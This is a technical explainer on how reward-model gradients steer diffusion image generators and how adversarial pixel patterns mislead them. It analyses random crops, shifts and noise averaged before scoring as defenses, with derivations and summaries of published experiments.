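# Reward ensembles and random augmentations as defenses against misleading guidance gradients in diffusion models

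## How does a reward model steer a diffusion model, and how can its gradient mislead?

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in small steps. During training, its network receives images with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often a few dozen times, removing some of the predicted noise each time. The network usually also takes a text prompt as input. Stable Diffusion works this way, and FLUX.1, a newer image generator, uses a close variant.

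This training teaches a network to imitate its training images, but users mostly want images that fit the prompt and look good. A reward model is a second network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a score meant to track human judgment of these qualities. Since the score is a differentiable function of the pixels, its gradient gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score. Reward guidance uses this gradient to adjust the image while the diffusion model is still generating it. It needs no retraining and works with published reward models.

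A reward model's gradient can mislead because a change that raises the score often fails to improve the image or makes it worse. Two defenses take little compute and act within the guided step. One scores many randomly cropped, shifted or noised copies of the image, and the other averages the gradients of several reward models.

### One guided step

Write $x_0$ for a clean image and $x_t$ for its noisy version at step $t$. In the notation of Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, and $\sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Ordinary reward models have learned from finished pictures only, so their scores for $x_t$ itself mean little. The guided step works around this:

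1. The diffusion network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts its noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.
2. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the clean-image estimate, a one-step guess of the final picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

3. The reward model scores the estimate against the prompt $c$, which gives $r(\hat{x}_0, c)$.
4. Backpropagation, the chain rule applied layer by layer from output to input, carries the gradient of the score through the reward model and then through the diffusion network. The result is the guidance gradient, $g_t = \nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat{x}_0, c)$.
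5. The sampler takes its normal denoising step to $x_{t-1}$ and then adds $\eta\, g_t$. The factor $\eta$ is the guidance scale.

Shen and colleagues write the update for a loss, which guidance should lower, so they subtract the gradient where a reward requires adding it.

The formula in the second line computes the average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Early in sampling, there are so many of these images that their average is blurry. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, compared one-step estimates with full 50-step generations for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field" and found the estimates inaccurate at high noise levels. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) also describes a mismatch between the estimate and the final image, which is worst at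 the start of sampling.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, tracked the scores of one-step estimates over a run of 40 denoising steps. Every estimate scored low for the first 15 steps, and the scores reliably separated good generations from bad ones only after about step 30. For much of a run, the guidance gradient therefore comes from a score that carries little information about the final picture. The original form of classifier guidance avoids the need for one-step estimates by training a scorer directly on noisy images, but Wallace and colleagues point out that few such scorers are publicly available.

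### Three uses of the same gradient

Guidance applies the reward gradient to the partially denoised image. The same gradient can instead change the initial noise or the diffusion model's weights.

Optimizing the starting noise means generating a complete image, scoring it, passing the gradient back to the noise, adjusting the noise and generating again. Wallace and colleagues introduced this for diffusion models under the name DOODL. Storing every intermediate state would take close to a terabyte of memory for a large model with 50 steps, so they used a sampler that can run backward and recompute those states. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) uses generators that need only one denoising step, so 50 rounds of adjustment take 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with ten minutes or more for DOODL.

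Fine-tuning changes the model once, for all later images, so generating them takes no more computation than before. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, scores the clean-image estimate at a randomly chosen late step and uses the gradient of that score to update the weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which scores the finished image and passes the gradient back through the last few sampling steps, or just the last one.

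In guidance, the reward model scores blurry estimates, and any damage is limited to one image. In noise optimization, it scores finished images, and every change passes through a generator with fixed weights. Eyring and colleagues expect such a generator to be largely safe from reward hacking as long as the noise remains statistically ordinary. Fine-tuning has no such constraint unless the experimenter adds one. Thousands of updates accumulate in the weights, so a flaw in the reward can affect every image the model generates. The evidence on random views and reward ensembles comes from all three settings, and some comes from language models, so a defense's success in fine-tuning is only suggestive evidence that it will work in guidance.

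### The reward models that recur

Most of these experiments draw on five scores, four of which build on CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching pairs close together. CLIPScore measures how close an image's vector is to its text's vector. PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), is also computed as CLIP does it, by multiplying the inner product of the two vectors by a learned constant, but its network was trained further on people's choices between two images. According to Clark and colleagues, HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) starts from the same network but uses different preference data. ImageReward uses BLIP, another image-and-text network. The LAION aesthetic score, named after its publisher, comes from a small predictor that takes CLIP's image vector as input. Wallace and colleagues describe this predictor as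 a single linear layer, while Clark and colleagues describe it as a feedforward network.

| Reward model | Backbone | Training data | Takes the prompt into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, in whichever version the experimenter picks | Images with captions, no preference judgments | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 examples of choices by users of a public web app | Yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Annotators' choices between two images, for prompts from DiffusionDB (a collection of real user prompts) and COCO photo captions | Yes |
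| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from annotators' rankings, for prompts from DiffusionDB | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP ViT-L | Human ratings of images from 1 to 10 | No |

None of them predicts human preference very well, even for ordinary images. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore reached an accuracy of 70.5 percent, against 68.0 percent for human experts who did not know what the original user had in mind. ImageReward reached 61.1 percent, and the aesthetic score 56.8 percent, no better than random guessing. On the test set of Xu and colleagues, ImageReward reached 65.1 percent and CLIP similarity 54.8 percent. Each team's model scored highest on its own data, which is a reason to treat the rankings with caution. These accuracies also come from images that nobody had optimized against the score, whereas guidance pushes images toward regions where the reward model may have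 had no human judgments to learn from.

### Why adversarial patterns are cheap

An adversarial pattern is a change to an image that raises a model's score without the change in content that the score is meant to measure. A linear score shows why such patterns cost so little. Let

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i,$$

where each $x_i$ is one color value of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now move every input by a small amount $\delta$ in its favorable direction: up where $w_i$ is positive, down where it is negative. The score rises by $\delta \sum_i |w_i|$, which equals $\delta$ times the number of inputs times the mean absolute gradient.

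A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute gradient is 0.001. (This value is illustrative; it does not come from a measurement on any reward model.) Let $\delta$ be 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The score then rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

Hardly anyone would notice a change of one brightness level. Each input contributes only about four millionths to the score, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign, so they add up. If each input went up or down at random with equal probability, and all gradients had the same size, the average gain would be zero and the typical change in the score would be about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than when the contributions share a sign. A single gradient computation gives the favorable direction for every input, and guidance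 repeats that computation at every step.

Real reward models are nonlinear, so the calculation holds only for small changes. In guidance, the gradient also passes through the diffusion network, and later denoising steps may remove part of what the gradient added. The problem still occurs despite these complications, at least for image classifiers. Shen and colleagues steered a diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs. One run failed to give the intended result even though the classifier's loss fell to a low level.

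In another test they left out the diffusion model, started from a random background and followed the classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the result did not resemble the target, a cock or a goldfinch. It did when the classifier had been trained on noisy images or had undergone adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to fool the model). This comparison relies on looking at a few pictures, and it covers only classifiers. Reward models built on CLIP or BLIP are also large vision networks trained without these methods, so they probably behave similarly, but this test does not establish that.

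### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means that the optimized reward rises while quality as people judge it stagnates or falls. In one form, the fine patterns just described raise the reward without improving the picture, and people barely see them. In the other, the picture has visible distortions, missing objects or a garish style, and the reward model wrongly gives it a high score.

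Fine-tuning has produced clear cases of the visible kind. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic score, the images first improved, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Training on HPSv2 made images more colorful and less photorealistic. Fine-tuning on human preference scores also produced elaborate detail where the prompt asked for a simple drawing. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the score rose, but image quality degraded after many training steps. The team also applied dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to the aesthetic predictor, but the images still collapsed even at a rate of 95 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if the high score did not depend on a fragile arrangement of pixels.

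The damage is milder in noise optimization. Eyring and colleagues optimized the starting noise of SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, for CLIPScore alone. A benchmark score for giving objects the right colors rose from 0.55 to 0.66, while the aesthetic score fell slightly, from 5.65 to 5.48. The aesthetic score came from another reward model rather than from human ratings.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives examples of misleading guidance from FLUX.1 steered with ImageReward. A prompt for an archaeologist brushing old talismans gave a scene without a brush, and a prompt for a split scene of a miner above and below ground lost the split. The paper also tests a reward defined as the mean blue value minus the mean red and green values. Guidance with this reward turned the picture a flat blue and removed the artist the prompt asked for. Because this reward is a fixed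 sum over pixels, quirks of a learned reward model cannot explain the failure.

Dandapanthula and Boffi trace the problem to the guided step. Ideally, guidance would sample from the model's own distribution with each image reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. At a noisy step this requires averaging $e^{\lambda r}$ over all the final images that could still result, and practical methods approximate that average with one or a few sampled guesses. They solved the case of a Gaussian distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target point exactly. In a direction where $\lambda$ times the variance equals 1, their formulas show that correct sampling moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and leaves a third of the variance. Guidance with a single guess moves the mean about 8 percent past the target and leaves 14 percent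 of the variance. In this Gaussian case, the gradient from the clean-image estimate equals the average gradient from a single guess, so the standard guided step has the same error. More guesses help slowly, since the distance from the single-guess result grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log k}$ for $k$ guesses. The Gaussian result is proven, but real images are not Gaussian, and the image examples are a handful of pictures without human ratings.

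A badly set guidance scale can also cause visible defects. *Dreamguider* (2024) attributes artifacts and color shifts to too much or too little guidance at intermediate steps.

Some cases fall between the two kinds. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model so that ResNet-50 would classify its images of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. The change is visible, but it exploits the classifier's reliance on texture, much as an adversarial pattern would.

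How well each defense can work depends on the type of error. Shifting an image by a few pixels moves a fine pattern away from the positions it was optimized for, so the pattern may lose much of its effect. Shifts and crops don't remove oversaturation, however. Averaging in a second reward model helps with oversaturation only if that model gives oversaturated pictures lower scores, and two models with the same CLIP backbone may well make the same mistake.

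## How are random crops, shifts and noise applied before scoring?

Random augmentation changes the image before the reward model scores it, to make fine adversarial patterns less effective. Besides crops, shifts and noise, the changes can include flips and color shifts. The reward model scores several randomly transformed copies of the image, called views, and the sampler follows the gradient of their average score.

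### The procedure

With $N$ views, one guided step runs as follows:

1. The diffusion network turns the noisy image $x_t$ into the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$, as in ordinary guidance. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so a decoder network first converts the estimate into pixels.
2. The sampler draws $N$ random transformations, $T_1, \dots, T_N$.
3. It applies each transformation to $\hat{x}_0$, which gives $N$ views.
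4. It resizes every view to the input size of the reward model, often 224 by 224 pixels.
5. The reward model scores each view against the same prompt $c$.
6. The sampler averages the $N$ scores.
7. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this average to $\hat{x}_0$ and then through the diffusion network to $x_t$. The sampler multiplies the result by the guidance scale and adds it to the image.

The sampler draws new transformations at the next step. Because the $N$ gradients merge at $\hat{x}_0$, adding views requires more passes through the reward model but not through the diffusion network.

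This procedure raises the view-averaged reward,

$$\bar{r}(x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\, r(T(x), c) \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over all transformations the sampler could draw, weighted by their probability. (*FuseDream* (2021) defines its score in the same way, with CLIP as the scorer.) A handful of views only approximates this average. If the draws are independent, the random error in the gradient shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$, so 16 views leave a quarter of the error that one view would have.

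The reward model has to score each copy before the sampler averages the scores, because averaging the shifted copies first would produce a blurred image. *CLIPDraw* (2021), a method for making line drawings from text, adds the scores instead, which also works. In guidance, a sum over 16 views gives a gradient 16 times as large as the average, so the guidance scale has to be 16 times smaller for the same effect.

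### How the gradient gets back to the pixels

The reward model's gradient first tells us how to change the pixels of a view. Guidance needs to know how to change the pixels of the original image. The chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_x\, r(T(x), c) = J_T^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, r(v, c)\,\Big|_{v = T(x)}$$

Here $v$ is the view, and $J_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of each view pixel with respect to each image pixel. A transformation is differentiable, in the sense that matters here, if this matrix exists and carries useful information. For the common transformations it has a simple form:

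- **Crop.** A crop copies some pixels and drops the rest. Each gradient value returns to the pixel it came from, and pixels outside the crop get zero.
- **Resizing.** When resizing averages a block of pixels into one, the gradient of that one pixel divides equally among the pixels in the block.
- **Shift.** A shift of 5 pixels to the right moves the gradient 5 pixels back to the left. A shift by a fraction of a pixel mixes neighboring pixels, and the gradient divides between them in the same proportions.
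- **Flip.** Mirroring the image means mirroring the gradient on its way back.
- **Added noise.** If $T(x) = x + \sigma n$, where $n$ is random noise and $\sigma$ its strength, each view pixel changes one for one with its image pixel. The gradient therefore returns unaltered. Noise still has an effect, because the reward model computes its gradient at the noisy view rather than at the clean image.

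The random choices need no derivative because they are constants once the sampler has drawn them. The program can therefore round a crop's size and position to whole pixels without blocking the gradient. Rounding the pixel values would block it, because storing an image with 256 brightness levels turns a smooth range of values into a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression also involves rounding. Guidance can use such transformations only through a smooth approximation.

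### The crop rule in DOODL

How much a crop changes the picture depends on its size. Wallace and colleagues, who optimized the starting noise of Stable Diffusion in DOODL, took 16 square crops of each generated image. Their code came from diffusers, a public software library for diffusion models, and it sets the side of each crop as

$$\text{side} = M + (S - M)\, r^{\,0.3},$$

where $S$ is the side of the image, $M$ is the input size of the scoring model, and $r$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program then picks a position at random from all those where the crop fits inside the image, and shrinks the crop to $M$ by $M$ pixels by averaging blocks.

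Take an image of 512 pixels and a model with a 224-pixel input. For $r = 0.5$, the power $0.5^{0.3}$ is about 0.81, so the side is $224 + 288 \times 0.81$, or about 458 pixels. Since $r$ is uniform, half of all crops are larger than this and half are smaller. The library's default exponent is 1, which would give much smaller crops:

| $r$ (also the share of crops that are smaller) | Side with exponent 0.3 | Share of the image area | Side with exponent 1 |
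|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 296 | 33% | 227 |
| 0.1 | 368 | 52% | 253 |
| 0.5 | 458 | 80% | 368 |
| 0.9 | 503 | 97% | 483 |

So under this rule, nine in ten crops cover more than half of the picture. A typical crop shows the scene slightly enlarged and shifted, with a strip missing at the edges.

The rule also distributes the gradient unevenly across the image. A 458-pixel crop can start at 55 positions in each direction, and only the first position in both includes the top left pixel, a 1 in 3,025 chance. Over all crop sizes, fewer than 1 percent of crops contain a given corner pixel, while nearly all contain the center. The corners therefore get almost no direct signal from the reward model. This matters less in DOODL than it would in guidance, because the gradient continues through the whole generation process to the starting noise, where a change can affect any part of the image.

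### From noisy gradients to adversarial patterns

Augmenting images before scoring them is older than reward guidance for diffusion models, and its users have given two different reasons for it. One is to get steadier gradients, which was the aim in *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). This method, public since April 2021, generates images with VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of latent vectors into a picture in one pass. It adjusts the vectors for 400 rounds to increase the similarity CLIP measures between the picture and the text. Crowson and colleagues found the gradient from a single image "quite noisy". They argue that cropping, flipping and similar changes preserve most of what an image depicts, so averaging over many altered copies makes each update less erratic.

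Without augmentation, calling the gradient "noisy" can mean that it varies erratically across the image or between nearly identical images. It isn't random, since the same image and text always give the same gradient. Augmentation replaces the score with a smoother one, the reward averaged over views, but the random choice of views introduces randomness into the gradient. Using many views reduces that randomness.

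Crowson and colleagues also compare pictures made without augmentation, with one kind, and with all of them. In their judgment, affine transformations (combinations of shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing) reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates, perspective changes made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground better from the background. They base these impressions on a few examples, without ratings. Patches of unwanted texture often remained despite the augmentations, so the team added a penalty on large latent values.

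The second reason, also current by 2021, is to protect against adversarial patterns. CLIPDraw adjusts the curves of a drawing by gradient descent and scores a batch of augmented copies, because optimization without augmentation often produces adversarial images. *StyleCLIPDraw* (2022) uses random crops and perspective changes because the optimization can otherwise exploit minor flaws in CLIP and produce poor drawings that score well. *CLIPAG* (2023) describes using augmented views and not optimizing pixels directly as both standard remedies for CLIP's weakness to adversarial images.

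DOODL applies both remedies, but Wallace and colleagues rely mainly on the second. The gradient changes only the starting noise, and they expect the diffusion process to turn those changes into meaningful ones. They also combine the crops with momentum, a cap on the size of each gradient value and a little random noise after every update, so good results from DOODL are not evidence for the crops in particular.

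*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) comes closest to testing the views themselves. It uses Stable Diffusion to study image classifiers, for example by generating pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. The gradient changes the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt. For the disagreement pictures, the method takes 16 crops of each generated image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each crop, and averages the loss. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that standard deviation is about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The stated purpose is to prevent adversarial examples.

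Their evidence is a set of gradient maps for one photograph of a house finch. Each map shows how the pixels would have to change for a classifier to give a higher probability to "gold finch". Without augmentation, the map is speckled, and the strong values are not concentrated on the bird. Averaging over crops concentrates them there, and adding moderate noise can concentrate them further. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times the value used for generation, the map becomes so coarse that Augustin and colleagues call it unusable for optimization.

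This is consistent with views suppressing adversarial patterns, but the evidence is limited to one photograph and one classifier. It also shows only the direction of a single update, not the image that results from many. Augustin and colleagues rescaled each map separately, so the maps don't show how much weaker the averaged gradient is.

They regard the views as an extra precaution. In their experience, the diffusion model is already a strong safeguard because it mostly turns the gradient into meaningful changes. They cite earlier work in which using diffusion models to remove adversarial patterns from images made an ordinary classifier harder to fool. Their claim is plausible, but the finch maps don't test it, because they show the gradient for the pixels of a real photograph, without the diffusion model.

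Even with both safeguards, the scorer can still be wrong. Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that CLIP assigned to a class and another classifier did not. They got a spoon on a wooden table that CLIP classified as a "wooden spoon", and waffles that it classified as a "waffle iron". They then found real photographs of such scenes that led CLIP to the same mistakes, which concern visible content and involve no fine pattern.

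It is also doubtful how much of the diffusion model's protection carries over to guidance. In DOODL and DiG-IN, every change passes through a complete run of denoising. Guidance adds changes during denoising, so those added near the end go through only a few more steps. Results from guidance itself suggest that this matters. In *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) guide sampling with CLIP to repaint a picture in a style such as Cubism. Their unusual denoiser has no trained network and instead uses a formula to build each patch of the output from patches of a single reference image. At every step, they compute the gradient of the CLIP loss, averaged over augmented views and about a dozen wordings of the prompt, and use it to change the clean-image estimate directly. The set of augmentations comes from *Text2LIVE* (Bar-Tal, Ofri-Amar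 and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for editing images with CLIP.

Qiu and colleagues tried starting points ranging from a lightly noised version of the input picture to pure noise. They report that starting with more noise, which requires more denoising steps, reduced the noise that CLIP guidance leaves in the final image. The augmented views therefore didn't prevent all of CLIP's noise, and further denoising removed part of what remained. The comparison can't cleanly separate the effects because it covers one prompt, relies on visual inspection, and uses guidance that weakens toward the end of each run.

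| Method | What the gradient changes | Scoring model | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | Latent vectors of a one-pass generator | CLIP | Crops with flips, affine and perspective changes, color jitter and noise |
| DOODL | Starting noise of a diffusion model | CLIP, classifiers or the LAION aesthetic score | 16 crops |
| DiG-IN | Starting noise and prompt encoding of a diffusion model | Image classifiers, including CLIP | 16 crops with added noise |
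| Qiu and colleagues | Clean-image estimate during sampling | CLIP | Crops of 85 and 95 percent of the image size, scaling, flips and color jitter |

Only the method in the last row is guidance in the sense that it changes the image during sampling. None of the four methods uses PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward.

### What each transformation hides from the reward

A transformation protects against adversarial patterns by making the score depend less on certain properties of the image. If the prompt specifies one of these properties, the guidance gradient carries less of the information needed to produce it.

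Horizontal flips show this most clearly. Let $m(x)$ be the mirror image of $x$, and suppose the sampler flips each view with probability $p$. The view-averaged reward then differs between the two images by

$$\bar{r}(x, c) - \bar{r}(m(x), c) = (1 - 2p)\,\big(r(x, c) - r(m(x), c)\big).$$

With the usual flip probability of $p = 0.5$, an image and its mirror image get exactly the same view-averaged reward, however well the reward model can tell them apart. If the prompt asks for a dog to the left of a cat, a picture with the animals the wrong way round scores as well as the correct one, and mirrored lettering scores as well as readable lettering. At $p = 0.25$, half of the original difference in reward remains. Qiu and colleagues also use $p = 0.5$, but this does little harm in their case because the input picture already fixes the layout and the prompt only names a style.

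Color jitter randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of a view. If the hue can move all the way around the color wheel, a red car and a green car get nearly the same average score, so a prompt for a red car gives no useful signal about color. A narrow hue range may blur the difference between red and orange but still keeps red and green distinct. Changes in brightness also weaken the signal for prompts such as "a street at night".

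Crops hide an image's composition and the number of objects in it, but the reward model still scores each crop against the full prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for five birds and the image shows five, one of them 20 pixels from the left edge. A crop of 458 pixels from a 512-pixel image can start at 55 horizontal positions, and only 21 of them leave this bird whole. The other 34 cut into it, and some may remove it if it is small. The image then loses reward even though it matches the prompt. The average score is highest when every crop matches the entire prompt, which probably favors objects in the center and, with small crops, may also favor repeating them.

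Crowson and colleagues recognized that a crop can remove an important object but reported no problems from this in practice. But their example prompts mostly name one subject or scene and an artistic style, such as an astronaut in the style of van Gogh, so they hardly test the number or arrangement of objects. For prompts that depend on number or arrangement, large crops like those in DOODL are safer. One could also include the whole image among the views, so that at least one score covers the full composition.

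Shrinking a 512-pixel image to 224 pixels removes detail smaller than about two pixels, so a reward model can't penalize defects that small. A 224-pixel crop keeps the full resolution but shows only 19 percent of the image. Crop size therefore affects whether the gradient reflects more of the detail or the composition, and mixing sizes captures some of both.

Shifts hide little besides exact positions and whatever leaves the frame. Perspective changes and rotations hide the camera angle, which matters for a prompt such as "seen from directly above". Scaling hides how much of the frame an object fills.

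A little noise hides fine texture, including both the faint patterns it is meant to hide and real detail such as fur or fabric. With stronger noise, the image no longer resembles anything in the reward model's training data, so the score becomes meaningless. This is the problem that the clean-image estimate was meant to avoid. The finch maps suggest that the usable limit is below a standard deviation of 0.5 for the classifier that Augustin and colleagues used. A reward model trained differently may tolerate more or less noise.

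Crops can cause a milder version of the same problem. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were trained on human comparisons of whole images, so a crop that cuts off a head is an unusual input for them. A lower score may reflect the crop's bad framing rather than a fault in the image.

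## Why does averaging over random views weaken adversarial patterns, and which survive?

When the reward is averaged over random views, a change to the image raises it by the average of the increases across those views. With 49 equally likely shifts, one of which leaves the image in place, a pattern that adds 1 to the score only in the unshifted view raises the average by 1/49, or about 0.02. A change that adds 0.1 in every view raises the average by 0.1, about five times as much. Real improvements usually behave like the second change, because a cat shifted by three pixels still looks like a cat. Averaging therefore reduces the gain from patterns that depend on exact pixel positions or values, while keeping most of the gain from real improvements.

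How much less a pattern pays depends on the pattern and on the transformation. For shifts and for noise, simple models give exact numbers.

### What shifts remove

Take a single row of $n$ pixels and a linear reward $s(x) = \sum_m w_m x_m$. Let the shifts wrap around, so that pixels pushed out on the right come back in on the left. Moving the image $j$ pixels to the right then has the same effect on the score as moving the weights $j$ pixels to the left. The average score over $k$ adjacent shifts, from 0 to $k-1$ pixels, is therefore again linear, with the weights

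$$\bar{w}_m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_{m+j}.$$

Each weight becomes the mean of $k$ neighboring weights. Now let the weights form a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel, that is, with a period of $1/f$ pixels. In complex notation, moving the wave by $j$ pixels multiplies it by $e^{2\pi i f j}$, so the average multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{2\pi i f j} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1-e^{2\pi i f k}}{1-e^{2\pi i f}}.$$

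Since $|1-e^{i\theta}| = 2\,|\sin(\theta/2)|$, the strength of the wave shrinks by the factor

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f k)}{k\,\sin(\pi f)}\right|.$$

Averaging can also move the wave sideways. The pattern that gains most from the averaged reward therefore has the same period but may sit at a different position, and its gain is smaller by this factor. For seven adjacent shifts, the factor is:

| Period of the pattern in pixels | Share of its strength that remains |
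|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.995 |

Averaging over random shifts barely weakens patterns much wider than the range of the shifts. Larger shifts would weaken some of these patterns, but they also push more of the image out of the frame.

The reduction matters only relative to the rest of the gradient. If the reward contained only the period-4 wave, the averaged gradient would be the same wave moved by one pixel, at a seventh of its strength, and a guidance scale seven times larger would restore its full strength. But suppose the weights combine a period-4 wave of strength 5 with a period-128 wave of strength 1. Averaging reduces the fine wave to about 0.71 and the coarse wave to 0.995, so the coarse wave becomes the stronger of the two.

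In two dimensions, the factors for the two directions multiply. Horizontal shifts do nothing to a pattern that varies only from top to bottom, so the sampler has to shift in both directions. With a 7 by 7 grid of shifts, a pattern with a period of 4 pixels both ways keeps 1/49 of its strength. The same grid weakens the linear example from the beginning, in which changing each of 150,528 inputs by one brightness level raised the score by 0.59. If the weights are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, each average of 49 weights is typically seven times smaller than a single weight, and the gain falls to about 0.08.

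Real reward models are not linear, and a nonlinear model can respond to a fine texture wherever it appears. Consider the reward

$$r(x) = \Big|\sum_m x_m\, e^{-2\pi i m/4}\Big|^2,$$

which measures how much of a period-4 pattern the row contains, regardless of its position. A shift multiplies the sum by a number of absolute value 1, so every shifted view gets exactly the same score, and averaging over shifts removes nothing. Networks trained to recognize objects anywhere in a picture may well contain detectors of this sort. The cat-like textures that Clark and colleagues produced by fine-tuning against ResNet-50 are a plausible example.

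### What noise removes

For noise, what counts is how the reward changes as the pixel values change, not how fine the pattern looks. Pick a direction in the space of all images, and let $u$ be the distance the image has moved along it. Suppose the reward contains a ripple $a\sin(\omega u)$, where $a$ is its height and $\omega$ its frequency. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input moves the image along this direction by $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The average of the ripple over the noise is

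$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[a\sin(\omega(u+\sigma z))\big] &= a\sin(\omega u)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(\omega\sigma z)] + a\cos(\omega u)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(\omega\sigma z)]\\
&= e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\; a\sin(\omega u).
\end{aligned}$$

The term with $\mathbb{E}[\sin(\omega\sigma z)]$ vanishes because positive and negative values of $z$ are equally likely, and the average of the cosine is a standard property of the normal distribution. Both the ripple and its gradient shrink by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. For a linear component, the noise averages to zero:

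$$\mathbb{E}\big[b + w^{\top}(x+\sigma n)\big] = b + w^{\top}x.$$

Its gradient is $w$ at every noise level.

The first formula explains why averaging over noise can remove speckle from a gradient. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 0.1 units, added to a steady slope of 0.1, hardly changes the score. But the ripple's slope reaches 0.63, so the local gradient mostly follows the ripple. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value Augustin and colleagues used to generate images, leaves 0.7 percent of the ripple. The ripple's maximum slope falls below 0.005, while the steady slope stays at 0.1.

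A distance of 0.1 is tiny, however. Changing all 150,528 inputs by one brightness level moves the image by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.5 units. The same noise leaves 98 percent of a ripple that repeats every 1.5 units. Halving that ripple requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and at 0.5 the gradient maps of Augustin and colleagues were already too coarse to use.

Noise has so little effect here because it spreads over all directions. At a standard deviation of 0.05, it moves the image by about 19 units in total, but typically by only 0.05 along any one direction chosen in advance. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports a similar result for image classifiers. The network's outputs changed very little along random directions, but the output for a wrong class rose notably along a direction found by optimization. A model can therefore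 tolerate random noise and still have directions in which its score rises steeply.

Noise alone cannot remove a locally linear weakness. In the linear example, the gain stays at 0.59 however much noise the views contain. Shifts reduce it if neighboring weights are unrelated, which is a good reason to combine shifts with noise.

### The dog that stayed a dog

The clearest demonstration with a text-and-image score comes from *FuseDream* (2021), a method for generating images with CLIP and BigGAN. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on ImageNet photos of 1,000 object categories, that turns a latent vector into a picture in one pass. The basic recipe adjusts the latent vector to raise the picture's CLIP score for the text. FuseDream instead raises the AugCLIP score, which is the view-averaged reward $\bar{r}$ with CLIP as the reward model. The alterations are color changes,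 shifts, resizing and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. *FuseDream* makes the same argument as above, that an adversarial change has to fool CLIP on most of the copies at once. It adds that averaging makes the score smoother, and that the alterations do little harm to CLIP's accuracy because CLIP's training images already varied in color, viewpoint and position.

Two case studies support the argument. In the first, a small perturbation of a natural photograph, computed in a single gradient step, sharply raised the CLIP score but left the picture looking almost identical. The AugCLIP score was robust to the same kind of attack. Since the attack took only one step, we can't infer what a longer optimization could achieve.

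The second case is closer to guidance. The optimization started from a latent vector that BigGAN turned into a dog, with the text "A photo of a cat". With plain CLIP, the score rose, but the dog stayed a dog and only its colors changed slightly. With AugCLIP, the dog soon became a white cat. This run also raised the plain CLIP score by about as much as the failed run had, but the failed run had not raised the AugCLIP score as much. The theory predicts this asymmetry, because a real cat scores well with or without averaging over views, while an adversarial pattern depends on the exact image.

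Both cases are illustrations, and the paper doesn't report how often either score fails. The dog may also have survived partly because the optimization got stuck. FuseDream treats this as a related problem, and a smoother score helps with it too. The comparison applied all the alterations together, so it can't separate the effects of shifts from those of color changes or cutout.

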